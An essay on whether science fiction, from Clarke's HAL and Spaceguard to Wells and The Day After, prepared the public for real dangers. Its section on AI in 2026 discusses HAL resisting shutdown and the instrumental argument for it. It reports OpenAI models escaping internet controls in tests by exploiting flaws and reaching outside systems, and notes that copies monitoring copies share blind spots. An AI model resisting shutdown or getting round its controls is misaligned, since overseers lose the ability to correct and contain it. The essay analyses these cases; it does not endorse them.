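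I. J. Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) contains an argument that AI researchers still discuss. Good imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one such task, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

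So the influence ran in both directions. Good found the problem of control in science fiction, stated it more carefully, and then advised the makers of *2001*, which makes it harder to credit the film with putting the idea into circulation. Hardly any of his main argument appears in the film, however. HAL doesn't improve itself or design a successor, and it shows no interest in doing either.

Minsky's influence is easiest to see in how HAL looks. By his own later account, he visited the set, found the computer covered in coloured labels, and told Kubrick that a real one would probably consist of plain black boxes. Kubrick changed the set. One of the sleeping astronauts, Kaminsky, is named after Minsky.

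Minsky had helped to create HAL, but his views on the danger changed less than one might expect. He later warned that a superintelligent machine given a harmless mathematical problem might seize the Earth's resources to build more computers. But he found such scenarios hard to take seriously, because he was confident that people would test an AI thoroughly before using it. HAL is an awkward example for this view. It had a spotless record but failed after its owners gave it unusual orders for one mission. Tests without those orders might never have revealed the problem.

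Kubrick sought technical advice from more than fifty organisations, and the studio used this in its publicity. A 1968 brochure told the public that everything in *2001* could happen within three decades, encouraging audiences to expect this future rather than just imagine it. IBM, which had also helped, agreed to let the film-makers associate its name with the film as long as it was clear that the "equipment failure" had nothing to do with IBM's products. Evidently the company thought that HAL might affect audiences' opinion of real computers.

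Although the film was carefully researched, not every choice in it was a prediction. According to Dr. Dobb's, Clarke objected to the lip-reading scene because he thought no computer could ever read lips, but Kubrick insisted on it for the drama. Researchers have since built computers that read lips, so Kubrick's dramatic choice turned out to be accurate. Around the start of 2001, Minsky was asked when something like a real HAL might exist, and he gave a range of four to four hundred years.

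### A telephone network with a mind

Clarke had already imagined a very different kind of dangerous machine. In "Dial F for Frankenstein", a short story from the mid-1960s, every telephone in the world rings at the same moment one night in 1975. People who answer hear only a strange noise. A group of British telephone engineers half-jokingly suggest that the telephone network has woken up, and that the ringing was the cry of a newborn. They reason that satellites have just joined all the world's telephone systems into one, which has more switches than a brain has nerve cells. While they talk, reports come in of failures in other systems that depend on the network. By the time they take the idea seriously, it is too late, and the story ends with a grim joke about the telephone bell tolling for humanity.

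This machine has no designer, mission or face, and nobody has given it orders that could conflict. It doesn't hate anyone, and the engineers compare it to a baby finding out what its limbs can do. Someone like Bowman couldn't go into a room and disconnect it, because it consists of equipment all over the world that people need for other purposes.

The story is a poor account of how a mind might arise. Telephone exchanges don't learn, and connecting many of them gives no reason to expect thought. Real AI systems got their abilities through training, on which companies spent enormous sums. Clarke was more accurate about dependence. If people connect their banks, power stations and weapons to one network, a fault in it can reach all of them, and people may depend on the network too much to switch it off. HAL's story doesn't illustrate this danger, because HAL is isolated on a ship hundreds of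 millions of miles from Earth.

People usually name this as the Clarke story that influenced Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web. If so, a story about a network that ends human civilisation helped to interest him in building a network. This is only one anecdote, but it fits David Kirby's argument that a frightening machine in a story can still make the technology attractive.

### How well HAL matches AI in 2026

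Like HAL, a modern AI assistant can receive conflicting instructions. It may have rules from the company that trained it, further instructions from a business that uses it, and requests from a customer. Suppose a shop tells its assistant to be honest with customers and not to reveal next week's sale, and a customer asks whether prices are about to fall. The assistant can't answer fully without breaking one of the rules, but it can decline to discuss future prices. Much of the danger in Clarke's plot arises because HAL has no acceptable way to refuse, seemingly because Bowman and Poole mustn't even learn that there is a secret.

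HAL's resistance to shutdown also fits, though the film fits better than the novel. AI researchers who worry about shutdown usually argue that a system pursuing a goal will normally be less likely to achieve it after someone turns it off, so avoiding shutdown can be useful for almost any goal. HAL makes nearly the same argument in the film when he tells Bowman that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. In the novel, HAL acts from a fear of death, which a real AI system would not need to feel in order to resist shutdown.

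There are now real incidents to compare with the fiction. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got round controls meant to keep them off the internet. Rojas reports that they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited security flaws and gained access to outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. After investigating, OpenAI partly blamed the models' persistence. Faced with tasks they apparently couldn't solve, some of the AI agents gave up, while others put in more reasoning effort and tried increasingly risky methods.

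Rojas presents this as evidence that HAL's basic problem is no longer fictional, which is partly right. The models treated a restriction as an obstacle to finishing a task, much as HAL treated the crew. But nobody had ordered them to keep a secret, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't require fear or a breakdown. If persistence was the main cause, a model can get around its controls while trying to do an ordinary job, without the contradictions Clarke thought he needed. A reader who had learned from HAL to look for conflicting orders might have missed that possibility.

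The larger gaps concern the world outside the ship. *Discovery* flies for a government, and no rival company is hurrying to launch a cheaper computer first. People in Clarke's novel worry about the next breakthrough in computing, but he doesn't develop the idea. No one in *2001* uses an AI to commit a crime, either. David Stork, who edited the book in which Dennett's essay first appeared, wrote in 2020 that the most pressing dangers of AI would come from people misusing it deliberately, and that for quite some time the guilty mind would belong to a power-hungry human. The officials who order HAL to lie are careless and secretive, but they aren't power-hungry.

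HAL is also rare. Clarke explains that the model is extremely expensive and that only a few exist, whereas a company today can run a vast number of copies of a popular AI model at once. A flaw that would affect one ship can therefore appear everywhere that people use the model, and one person with tools can't remove it. Running many copies also weakens the safeguard that works best in the novel, where identical computers on Earth detect HAL's mistake. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another, both may make the same mistake, and the check would then miss it.

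### HAL or Skynet?

Rojas prefers HAL to Skynet as an example because Skynet makes the danger look like hatred. If people believe that AI becomes dangerous only when it wakes up and decides to be our enemy, they will feel safe as long as their AI seems friendly. HAL shows that a helpful system built by well-meaning people can do terrible things because of what they asked of it. Rojas cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who has argued that a catastrophe can happen without evil intentions if a machine is very capable and people can't state fully and correctly what they want.

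This seems right about the cause of the danger, but the two machines are more alike than they first appear. In *Terminator 2*, as Rojas himself recounts, Skynet launches its missiles after frightened humans try to shut it down. HAL begins to kill after learning of a plan to shut it down. In both stories, a machine has control of something vital and won't let people take it back.

HAL is not a very good example of misunderstanding either, because it understands people extremely well. It can read their lips, reassure them, and make them apologise for doubting it. A subheading in Rojas's article puts the real danger in an AI that "doesn't understand us", and Athena, the discarded computer with its rule about unattended ships, would have suited that argument better. Rojas does allow that HAL was given conflicting instructions, not an unclear one, but a casual reader could easily miss the difference.

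Skynet is a better warning than HAL about scale. It is a network, so destroying one machine doesn't stop it, and it can kill billions because governments gave it their weapons. HAL can kill only the people on one ship, and one determined man defeats it within hours. Someone who took *2001* as a guide might conclude that a malfunctioning AI will be in a known place, near someone able and willing to disconnect its memory.

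Public readiness depends partly on what each story would lead people to ask for. A person thinking of Skynet might want a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, which is a sensible and fairly specific demand. Someone who knows Clarke's explanation of HAL might ask who writes an AI system's instructions, whether its users can see them, and whether anything the system controls could stop people from switching it off. Those questions apply to many more of the AI systems people use in 2026 than a ban on nuclear control would. But the novel prompts them more readily than the film does. Neither HAL nor Skynet would give people much reason to ask about scam messages, or about a company that cuts short its safety tests because a competitor is about to launch.

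## Clarke and space: did his writing prepare the public?

Clarke told Congress in 1975 that nobody would have reached the Moon without the writers who made people think about it. Spaceflight is a good test of that claim because the rockets flew, several of the engineers wrote down where they got their ideas, and pollsters were asking Americans about the Moon as early as 1949. Four episodes from Clarke's career bear on the claim, though only two involve fiction: a technical article about satellites, a novel about the first Moon flight, a popular nonfiction book that supposedly reached President Kennedy, and a fictional asteroid watch whose name NASA borrowed.

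### The relay satellite

*Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (Clarke, 1945), a four-page article in the British magazine *Wireless World*, started from a practical problem. A television station could serve an area only about a hundred miles across, so covering a continent would take long chains of relay stations, and no chain could cross an ocean.

His answer relied on the fact that satellites further from the Earth take longer to go round it. At 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre, an orbit takes 24 hours, so a satellite above the equator keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and seems to stay still in the sky. Three such satellites, evenly spaced, could cover the globe.

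Clarke also calculated how much power the satellite would need. With a simple aerial, it would take about 94 kilowatts to give listeners a standard signal, because most of the energy would miss the Earth. An array of aerials pointed at the Earth would make the signal about 80 times stronger, cutting the power needed to about 1.2 kilowatts. London's television service was using about 3 kilowatts to reach an area less than fifty miles in radius.

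Clarke wrote all of this as nonfiction, although parts of it sound like fiction now. He expected crews to live on the satellites, and he thought engineers would probably have atomic rockets within twenty years. *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts Communication by Geosynchronous Satellites* traces the idea of the orbit to a 1929 book by Herman Potočnik, which Clarke listed in his references under the author's pen name, Noordung. Clarke's contribution was to describe how such satellites could serve as a worldwide broadcasting system, but Uri notes that people often wrongly credit him with the geostationary satellite itself.

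The engineers who built the early satellites don't seem to have used Clarke's article. John Pierce, who directed communications research at Bell Telephone Laboratories, needed a subject for a talk to radio engineers in 1954. He recalls in *ECHO* that he had missed the article and thought the idea was "just in the air". He calculated that existing microwave equipment could send signals across oceans by satellite, and published the result in 1955. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, he helped persuade NASA to launch Echo, a metal-coated balloon 100 feet across that reflected radio signals back to Earth. Pierce and his colleague Rudolf Kompfner learned of Clarke's article only around March 1959, and cited it from then on.

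Harold Rosen led the team at Hughes Aircraft that built Syncom, the first satellites to work in a 24-hour orbit. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Spin Doctors*, he knew nothing of Clarke's idea when he began. A colleague showed him a paper by Pierce and Kompfner instead. Rosen's own account, *Syncom*, begins with Sputnik and with the Soviet switch from bombers to missiles, which took away his department's main radar project.

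Inventors have reasons to stress their independence, but Pierce is easier to believe because he credited Clarke as soon as he found the article. Whalen, in *Communications Satellites*, a short history for NASA, also concludes that Clarke's article "apparently had little lasting effect". The Irish Times obituary of Pierce, *At forefront of the development of global communication*, says he put Clarke's theory into practice, which is a simpler account than Pierce's own.

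Clarke may still have influenced Pierce indirectly, by helping to put the idea of relay satellites "in the air". In a foreword to Tedeschi's *Live Via Satellite* (1989), Clarke says he promoted them so widely in books and articles that by the mid-1950s everyone seriously interested in space travel must have known about them, though few knew where the idea came from.

But Clarke also thought he might have been unconsciously influenced by stories George O. Smith published in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1942 and 1943, about a station that relayed messages between Earth and Venus. Clarke had enjoyed the stories, and Pierce reminded him of them. Pierce published 22 science fiction stories of his own and says he came to satellites through science fiction. So fiction, mostly other people's, probably did help here by giving engineers something to calculate.

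Without Clarke's article, satellite communication would almost certainly have arrived at about the same time. Clarke thought someone else would have published the idea by 1950 "at the very latest". That may have been optimistic, but a few years' delay would hardly have mattered, because nobody could launch a satellite until 1957. His one visible intervention came in October 1961, when he suggested at a conference that engineers should aim to broadcast the 1964 Tokyo Olympics by satellite. The suggestion reached Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who put it in a speech the next day. But Clarke admits he had picked it up from other people a few days earlier, and NASA had already ordered three Syncom satellites in August.

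The public had little to do with the development of communication satellites, and television viewers didn't have to understand orbits to watch the Olympics by satellite. If anything, popular expectations were a distraction. Pierce remembers that many people saw Sputnik as the start of manned exploration, the old dream of science fiction, while he wanted to launch a balloon. Most people who heard about communication satellites "wanted everything at once". A military panel on which he served passed over the balloon in favour of a full working system, and the Defense Department spent $170 million on a satellite too heavy for any existing rocket before giving up. Pierce published an article called "Let's be Practical About Space" in 1960, but he doesn't blame science fiction for the panel's decision.

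### A novel meant as propaganda

Clarke wrote *Prelude to Space* in 1947, during a summer break from university. In a preface added in 1976, he admitted that it was partly propaganda, written when many scientists scoffed at the idea of rockets leaving the atmosphere. The plot, as described in Black Gate's *We Have Launch*, is slight. In 1978, an organisation based in London prepares to send the first ship to the Moon from a five-mile track in the Australian desert. The historian Dirk Alexson arrives to record the project, and the engineers explain to him how the ship works and why anyone should go.

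This is rather well designed as persuasion. The vast distances of space put Alexson off at first, but he gradually loses his unease as he learns more, so a doubtful reader can change along with him. Albert Bandura's theory of learning from characters would predict that he persuades people better than an enthusiast would.

Much of the book's case for spaceflight is moral. In one passage, Clarke suggests that settling the planets would make national quarrels look small and use up energy that might otherwise go into wars. The mission's planners promise to "take no frontiers into space". The novel is propaganda for a view of history as well as for spaceflight. Clarke had been reading the historian Arnold Toynbee, who studied how civilisations rise and decay, and he ends the novel with a new Renaissance that follows a second Dark Age.

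Clarke's novel *Prelude to Space* reached few of the people it needed to reach. An essay on its publishing history, also called *Prelude to Space*, reports that for several years no publisher wanted it. It came out in early 1951 as the third in a line of magazine-sized science fiction paperbacks. Clarke expected a print run of 150,000, though the line soon faded. An American hardback followed in 1954 with a printing of 5,000, and a mass-market paperback came out the same year. The *New York Times* reviewer called the novel a find "for every science-fiction fan", but those fans were probably the Americans who least needed persuading that people would go to the Moon.

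The dates also weaken John Clute's claim that Clarke's first novels helped shape the young rocket scientists who went on to create NASA. NASA opened in 1958, seven years after *Prelude to Space* came out, and many of its senior engineers had been building rockets since the 1930s and 1940s. Clarke may have influenced some of the younger ones. The best-known scientist to credit him, the astronomer Carl Sagan, called *Interplanetary Flight* "a turning point in my scientific development", according to Centauri Dreams' *Clarke* (2013), but that book is nonfiction and has equations in an appendix.

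Older fiction has a much better claim than Clarke's to have influenced spaceflight. In the history thesis *Celestial Visions*, Hajramezan (2021) finds that the Russian Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the German-Romanian Hermann Oberth both began working on spaceflight after reading Jules Verne. The American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard traced his interest to a version of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* that he read in 1898. Clarke cited Verne and Wells to Congress, and he was right about their importance, at least for the engineers. It is hard to think of a rocket that would have flown later without Clarke's own novel *Prelude to Space*.

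### Who convinced Americans about the Moon?

*Would you go to the moon?* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) collects nearly eighty years of American polls about space. In 1949 Gallup asked whether "men in rockets" would reach the Moon within 50 years, and 15% said yes. About five years later the figure was 38%. In 1957, around 40% expected a landing within the next quarter-century or so, while 14% gave answers that the pollsters classified as "never, silly".

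The rise from 15% to 38% is large, and it happened before Sputnik. Clarke can claim some of the credit, but more for *The Exploration of Space* than for his novel. *The Exploration of Space* was a factual book for general readers, published in Britain in 1951 and in the United States in 1952. The American Book-of-the-Month Club chose it, which brought it to people who might never have picked up a science fiction magazine. A plate at the end showed his network of relay satellites.

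The public had other major sources of ideas about space travel besides Clarke. Between 1952 and 1954 *Collier's*, a general-interest magazine, published a series of articles by Wernher von Braun, the engineer who had built Germany's V-2 rocket and then moved to the United States. The artist Chesley Bonestell supplied some of the pictures. Project Syndicate's *The Dream of Space*, a commentary from 2007, presents Clarke and von Braun together as the men who laid out the steps into space, and says that both met "a wall of skepticism" at first. Walt Disney's television series on space travel began in 1955, probably too late to affect the 38%. Hollywood also made films about space travel, and American scientists had been launching captured V-2s and photographing the Earth from them since the late 1940s.

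Because all this happened within a few years, the polls can't show how much each part contributed. The book club and *Collier's* are more likely causes than *Prelude to Space* because they reached far beyond science fiction fans. Both offered fact or reasoned forecasts, but the forecasts also resembled fiction in some ways. Although von Braun's space station came without a plot, it existed only in words and paintings, and showing people a machine that looks as if it would work is close to what David Kirby means by a prototype in a film.

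If Clarke had never written *The Exploration of Space*, *Collier's* would still have printed von Braun's articles, and American opinion would probably have moved nearly as far. His influence may have been greater in Britain, where he chaired the British Interplanetary Society, but these polls covered only Americans.

Hajramezan gives fiction a larger role, arguing in a thesis that space stories and films produced "a cultural environment" in the United States that was receptive to space travel. But Hajramezan also cites the spaceflight historians Alexander Geppert and Steven Dick, who warn against assuming that imagination leads to reality in any simple way. Hajramezan accepts that imagination sometimes played a small role compared with Cold War tensions.

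### The book and the president

Late in life, Clarke made a bolder claim for *The Exploration of Space*, that von Braun had used it to convince President Kennedy that people could go to the Moon. In *'Evil empire' strikes back* (2003), a book review for Times Higher Education, Clarke said he had "learnt only recently" of this from Carol Rosin, whom he described as von Braun's secretary.

This evidence is thin because about forty years separate the event from the review, and Clarke doesn't say whether Rosin saw it happen or heard about it from von Braun. The story also flatters the man telling it. Still, it isn't absurd, since von Braun knew how to sell spaceflight to people who weren't engineers, and an illustrated book would have been sensible to show a busy politician. A letter or diary entry from 1961 that mentioned the book would make the story much stronger.

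Even if it is true, Kennedy had other reasons to think a landing was possible. According to Project Syndicate, NASA's long-range plan of 1959 already included most of the steps that Clarke and von Braun had proposed. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit, and Kennedy announced the Moon goal six weeks later. It is hard to believe he would have decided differently if von Braun had brought one of his own *Collier's* articles to the meeting. Impressing one president with a factual book also would not show whether fiction prepares the public.

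### Expecting a landing and paying for one

Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing* (2025) reports that in a Gallup poll taken after Kennedy announced the goal in 1961, 58% opposed it and 33% supported it. *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon* finds that support for continuing to send people to the Moon rose above 50% only once during the Apollo programme, in October 1965. More than half thought Apollo was worth the money only around the time of the first landing in 1969. By 1970, the share who thought so was 39% in a Harris poll that Edwards-Levy cites.

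Some of this depends on how pollsters word the question. In a 2003 survey, support for a new Moon programme was 22 points lower when the question mentioned "spending billions of dollars". But taxpayers in the 1960s were spending billions, so a question that mentions the cost is arguably fairer.

This is a serious problem for what Clarke told Congress. He was probably right that writers made people think about the Moon, and by the mid-1950s many more Americans expected a landing than in 1949. But public readiness, in the sense used here, includes supporting a workable response, and most Americans didn't support the Moon program, though the government went ahead anyway. Without the books, articles and films, support might have been far below 33%, perhaps low enough to stop Kennedy. No poll can rule that out, but it is a weaker claim than Clarke's.

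*Prelude to Space* was also a poor guide to the argument Americans eventually had. Although it includes a politician whose constituents want to know why anyone should go to the Moon, its one determined opponent is a religious fanatic who tries to sabotage the ship and dies of radiation poisoning. Real opponents mostly worried about the cost. The Moon also became part of the national rivalry instead of making such rivalries look small. In December 1959, according to Marist Poll, 44% of Americans expected the Soviet Union to get a man there first, and 35% expected the United States to.

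Apollo has become more popular in retrospect. By the fiftieth anniversary of the landing, a record 64% of Americans told Gallup that the space programme had been worth its cost. Someone who knew only the later polls could easily assume that the country had always been enthusiastic, and credit the writers with an enthusiasm that hardly existed at the time.

### Spaceguard

Clarke wanted people to go into space, but Project Spaceguard concerns a danger, so it is the episode most like AI risk. His novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973) opens with an asteroid that destroys part of northern Italy in 2077. Governments then set up Spaceguard to prevent another impact. Decades later, the system detects an apparent asteroid that turns out to be an alien spacecraft, and the rest of the novel is about the spacecraft. Clarke needed Spaceguard to start his plot and spent only a few pages on it.

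Nearly twenty years later, Congress asked NASA how to find dangerous asteroids faster. The resulting report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (January 1992), acknowledged borrowing its name from Clarke's novel. It estimated that about two thousand asteroids more than a kilometre wide crossed the Earth's orbit, and that astronomers had found fewer than a tenth of them. One that size would strike less than once in 100,000 years on average, but it could ruin harvests around the world. At the rate of discovery then, finding nearly all of these asteroids would take several centuries. Six new telescopes, costing about $50 million to set up and $10–15 million a year to run, could do it in about 25 years.

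The novel supplied the name and a picture of a permanent, organised search, but not the reason for one. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. They had found unusual amounts of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, in a layer of clay from the time of the extinction. Their theory gave scientists a physical reason to think that an impact could change life across the planet. Clarke's novel couldn't do that, because its destruction of Italy was invented and so wasn't evidence of how large the real danger was.

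In 1991, the House committee that oversaw NASA reasoned that a large impact was extremely unlikely, but that its consequences would be so great that it was "only prudent" to assess the threat and prepare (quoted in Morrison, 2002, *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*). This reasoning depends only on a probability and an estimate of the damage. David Morrison, the NASA scientist who presented the 1992 plan to the committee, compared the search to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. This seems to me a good example of the use Wei Dai saw for fiction, because the scientists took an idea from a novel and got their probabilities from somewhere else.

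The novel had not prepared the public either. By 1992 it had been in print for nearly twenty years and had won science fiction's main prizes, yet Morrison recalled that there was "very little recognition or support" for dealing with asteroids outside that one committee. The borrowed name also didn't get the plan funded. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a history by NASA staff members Landis, Johnson and Fast, reports that the survey never took the form the 1992 report proposed.

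Then, in July 1994, astronomers watched pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. Landis and colleagues say this gave "significant impetus" to NASA's asteroid programme. It probably helped to turn a plan into an instruction, though it can't explain why Congress asked for the plan, since that request came several years earlier. Morrison says the committee set the search goal in 1995, while Landis and colleagues date Congress's directive to 1998. Either way, NASA was to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within about a decade. It had no money for six new telescopes, so astronomers adapted little-used old ones. They reached the goal at the end of 2010, about two years late.

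Without *Rendezvous with Rama*, the search would probably have gone much the same way under another name. Astronomers had started looking for such asteroids in the early 1970s, at about the time Clarke was writing the novel, and he had nothing to do with the Alvarez theory or the comet. He made a small contribution by supplying a memorable name, "Spaceguard", which became a loose term for all such efforts and perhaps made the project easier to discuss.

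Asteroid impacts were also an easier danger to prepare for than AI. Astronomers could count asteroids and work out their paths decades ahead. The search cost little by government standards, no company made money from asteroids, and the public only had to let a few astronomers do their work. Even so, NASA missed the goal Congress set in 2005, which was to find 90% of smaller asteroids, down to 140 metres across, by 2020. When Landis and colleagues wrote their history, after that deadline, more than 60% were still undiscovered, and NASA planned a 2027 launch for the space telescope designed to find them.

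## Nuclear weapons, hacking, genetics and pandemics: the historical record

People who think fiction can prepare the world for danger usually cite H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which foresaw the atomic bomb; *The Day After*, a television film that sobered Ronald Reagan; *WarGames*, a film about a teenage hacker, which changed American computer policy; and *Contagion*, a thriller that helped Britain get its Covid-19 vaccines. They rarely mention asteroids, a less dramatic example. Their opponents usually cite genetic engineering, as a technology that horror stories turned the public against.

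The same four questions apply to all of these claims. Did the story come before the real thing? Did it reach many people? Did anyone measure a later change in opinion or policy? Was the picture accurate enough to help?

### Wells, Szilard and the atomic bomb

H. G. Wells wrote *The World Set Free* in 1913, when nobody knew how to release the energy in atoms on demand. In the novel, scientists learn to make ordinary elements radioactive in 1933, within a few months of the real discovery, and industry adopts atomic power. In 1956 Britain and France go to war with Germany and Austria, atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities, and the survivors set up a world government. Wells got his physics from a popular book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, to which he dedicated the novel, so the basic idea had already appeared in nonfiction.

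According to the Nuclear Museum, his bomb explodes continuously, and a character looking down at one sees something like the crater of a small volcano. A real atomic bomb, by contrast, finishes exploding in about a millionth of a second.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read the novel in Berlin in 1932. According to the Nuclear Museum, it "triggered a fascination with atomic energy", but Szilard recalled that although the book made a great impression on him, he took it as fiction and did not start wondering whether such things could happen. He wasn't working in nuclear physics at the time. That same year Otto Mandl, who had arranged for Wells's books to appear in German, told him that only a heroic project such as leaving the Earth would stop people from destroying one another. Szilard answered that if he ever came to agree, he would probably go into nuclear physics, because only atomic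 energy could power the trip.

A scientist's dismissal of the idea started Szilard thinking. In September 1933, by then a refugee in London, he read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had called large-scale atomic energy "moonshine". Crossing a street soon afterwards, he saw how it might work. If an atom of some element split when it absorbed a neutron, and released two neutrons as it did so, those two could split two more atoms, whose neutrons could split four, then eight. After eighty doublings the number would be about 1.2 million billion billion, roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium.

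Szilard did not know which element would do this. He suspected beryllium, partly because physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied on particles that nobody had shown to exist. His colleagues weren't interested, and one told him that he might get money for such a fantastic scheme in Russia, but never in England. Their reaction was fairly reasonable, given what anyone knew at the time.

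The novel influenced what Szilard did next. He assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and later explained that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. In December 1938, after years of failure, he wrote to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard that uranium atoms split when they absorb neutrons, and he said that everything Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to me". Szilard was recalling this many years later, and people tend to improve such stories, but his account is easier to believe because he gives Wells less credit than he could have.

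Szilard used Wells's novel to recognise a danger early, but it is less clear that this helped. He wanted physicists to keep their results from the Germans. Enrico Fermi said "Nuts!", because he put the chance of a chain reaction at only 10%. Isidor Rabi, another physicist, replied that 10% is not a remote possibility "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard persuaded his colleagues in New York to hold back their papers for a few weeks, until a French team published similar results and the effort collapsed. That summer he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb. Wells had taught Szilard to fear atomic weapons, but he was more afraid that Germany would have them first, so he helped persuade the US government to look into building them.

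AI researchers have taken an interest in Szilard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a 72-page study by Katja Grace, who examined whether he foresaw a disruptive technology and successfully acted to reduce its risk. He foresaw nuclear weapons well enough once he had the physics. But Szilard was an expert, so his case is almost no evidence of how *The World Set Free* affected ordinary readers. Nobody polled them, as modern opinion polling did not exist in 1914.

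### *The Day After*

Researchers know much more about the audience of *The Day After*, a film the American network ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, puts that audience at about 100 million, more than half of American adults. The film follows farmers, doctors and airmen around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, through a nuclear attack and its aftermath. Most of the main characters are dead or dying of radiation sickness by the end.

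The Day After was broadcast in 1983, 38 years after the United States bombed Hiroshima, and film-makers had been showing atomic bombs destroying cities since the 1950s. But its depiction of nuclear war was more accurate than some of what officials were telling the public. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, had said that people could survive a nuclear war in ditches covered with doors and earth, "if there are enough shovels to go around". The film's writer, Edward Hume, drew on sources that included a 1979 congressional study of the effects of nuclear war, and a caption at the end warned viewers that a real attack would probably be worse.

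Both sides of American politics expected the film to change people's minds. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties. One of them boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives predicted that the film would cause hysteria. Because everyone knew the date weeks ahead, researchers could question people before and after the broadcast, which is hardly ever possible with a film.

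In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) describe random telephone surveys across the country on the night of the broadcast, some before it and some after. Miller and Quarles (1984) had interviewers telephone 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film and 232 afterwards, and ask whether they meant to watch it, which was a sensible check on self-selection. But these samples were small enough that a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. If opinion on some question was evenly split, the two groups could easily have differed by ten or twelve percentage points by chance.

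Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) used a stronger design in *Fallout From The Day After*. They surveyed people at home two weeks before the broadcast and surveyed the same people again afterwards, so they could see whether individuals had changed.

The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed scores of studies of the film in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). The film clearly changed how people pictured nuclear war. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman and a separate team found that people became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and their own chances of survival. People also thought about nuclear war more often, particularly those with less education, but this wore off after several weeks.

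People's views on what the government should do hardly changed after the broadcast. Fiske lists more than a dozen papers, none of which found a measurable effect on views about nuclear policy. The samples ranged from single classrooms to the whole country, and researchers questioned people anywhere from minutes to months afterwards. This is partly because 77% of Americans already favoured a mutual freeze, which left few people to convert. But that can't be the whole explanation, because researchers also found no change in attitudes to defence spending or in trust in the government's handling of war and peace, where there was presumably more room for change.

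Sources disagree about the film's other effects. Fiske reports that it did not affect how likely people thought nuclear war was, or whether they thought they could do anything about it. She cites early papers by Schofield and Pavelchak among her evidence, but in their 1989 article they report substantial changes in both beliefs. The article is the better guide to their own survey, but Fiske was summarising many surveys.

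Schofield and Pavelchak reported that after the broadcast people felt less able to help prevent a war, but more of them said they intended to take part in antinuclear activities. Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Newspapers and television had covered the debate about it for weeks, so even non-viewers had hardly escaped it. This makes it very hard to separate the effect of the story from the effect of the publicity.

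People who intend to act don't always do so. Many of those who contacted antinuclear groups wanted information more than they wanted to join. Others interpreted the film according to what they already believed. Overpeck describes a television news programme's interviews with two politically active families about the film. The Levys, who supported nuclear deterrence, saw it as propaganda meant to stop Americans from defending themselves, while the Bartons, who wanted a freeze, saw it as a slap in the face for the complacent. Neither family could point to a particular scene that had strengthened or challenged their view.

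The most useful finding for public readiness comes from Fiske's comparison of antinuclear activists with other people. Activists' opinions were only somewhat stronger. The main difference was that they thought about nuclear war often and believed citizens could help prevent it. *The Day After* got people thinking about nuclear war for a few weeks, but Schofield and Pavelchak's evidence suggests it weakened their belief that they could help prevent it. This is unsurprising, since the film's main characters never try to prevent the war, and it ends with a dying doctor in the ruins of his house. David Gergen, the White House communications director, had political reasons for criticizing the film, but he was right that it ignored the question of how to prevent such a war.

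### What Reagan wrote down

The film's most famous viewer was Ronald Reagan, who saw it early. Reagan's *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983 calls it "very effective" and records that it "left me greatly depressed". Admirers of the film quote these remarks more often than the conclusion he drew three sentences later, which matched his existing policy, that the United States had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and see that there was never a nuclear war.

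By the time of his *Diary Entry* for 18 November 1983, two days before the broadcast, Reagan was calling the film "anti-nuke" propaganda. He planned to have George Shultz, the secretary of state, appear on ABC straight afterwards and argue that it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing", and Shultz did so.

The same entry has better evidence of a president changing his mind, but that evidence doesn't involve the film. After talking with Shultz about the Soviet Union, Reagan wrote that its leaders were so afraid of attack that someone should tell them nobody in Washington intended one. Later that day his defence secretary and his top general briefed him on the American plan for a nuclear war, and he called the briefing "a most sobering experience".

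CNN's Lowry, in *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, writes that the film "almost surely" helped to hasten the end of the Cold War. The diaries don't support a claim that strong. Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy, and the president still put new missiles in Europe. In 1987 he did sign a treaty to remove missiles of that kind, and perhaps he still remembered how unpleasant it was to watch the film at Camp David. But by then he had been through a serious war scare, and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a deal, so the treaty would probably have succeeded without the film.

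### *WarGames* and a president's question

Reagan had seen another film that summer, *WarGames*, and the case that it changed something is much stronger. In the film, a teenager looking for new video games has his computer dial one phone number after another to find other computers. He gets into a military computer that simulates nuclear wars, starts a game, and nearly sets off a real war.

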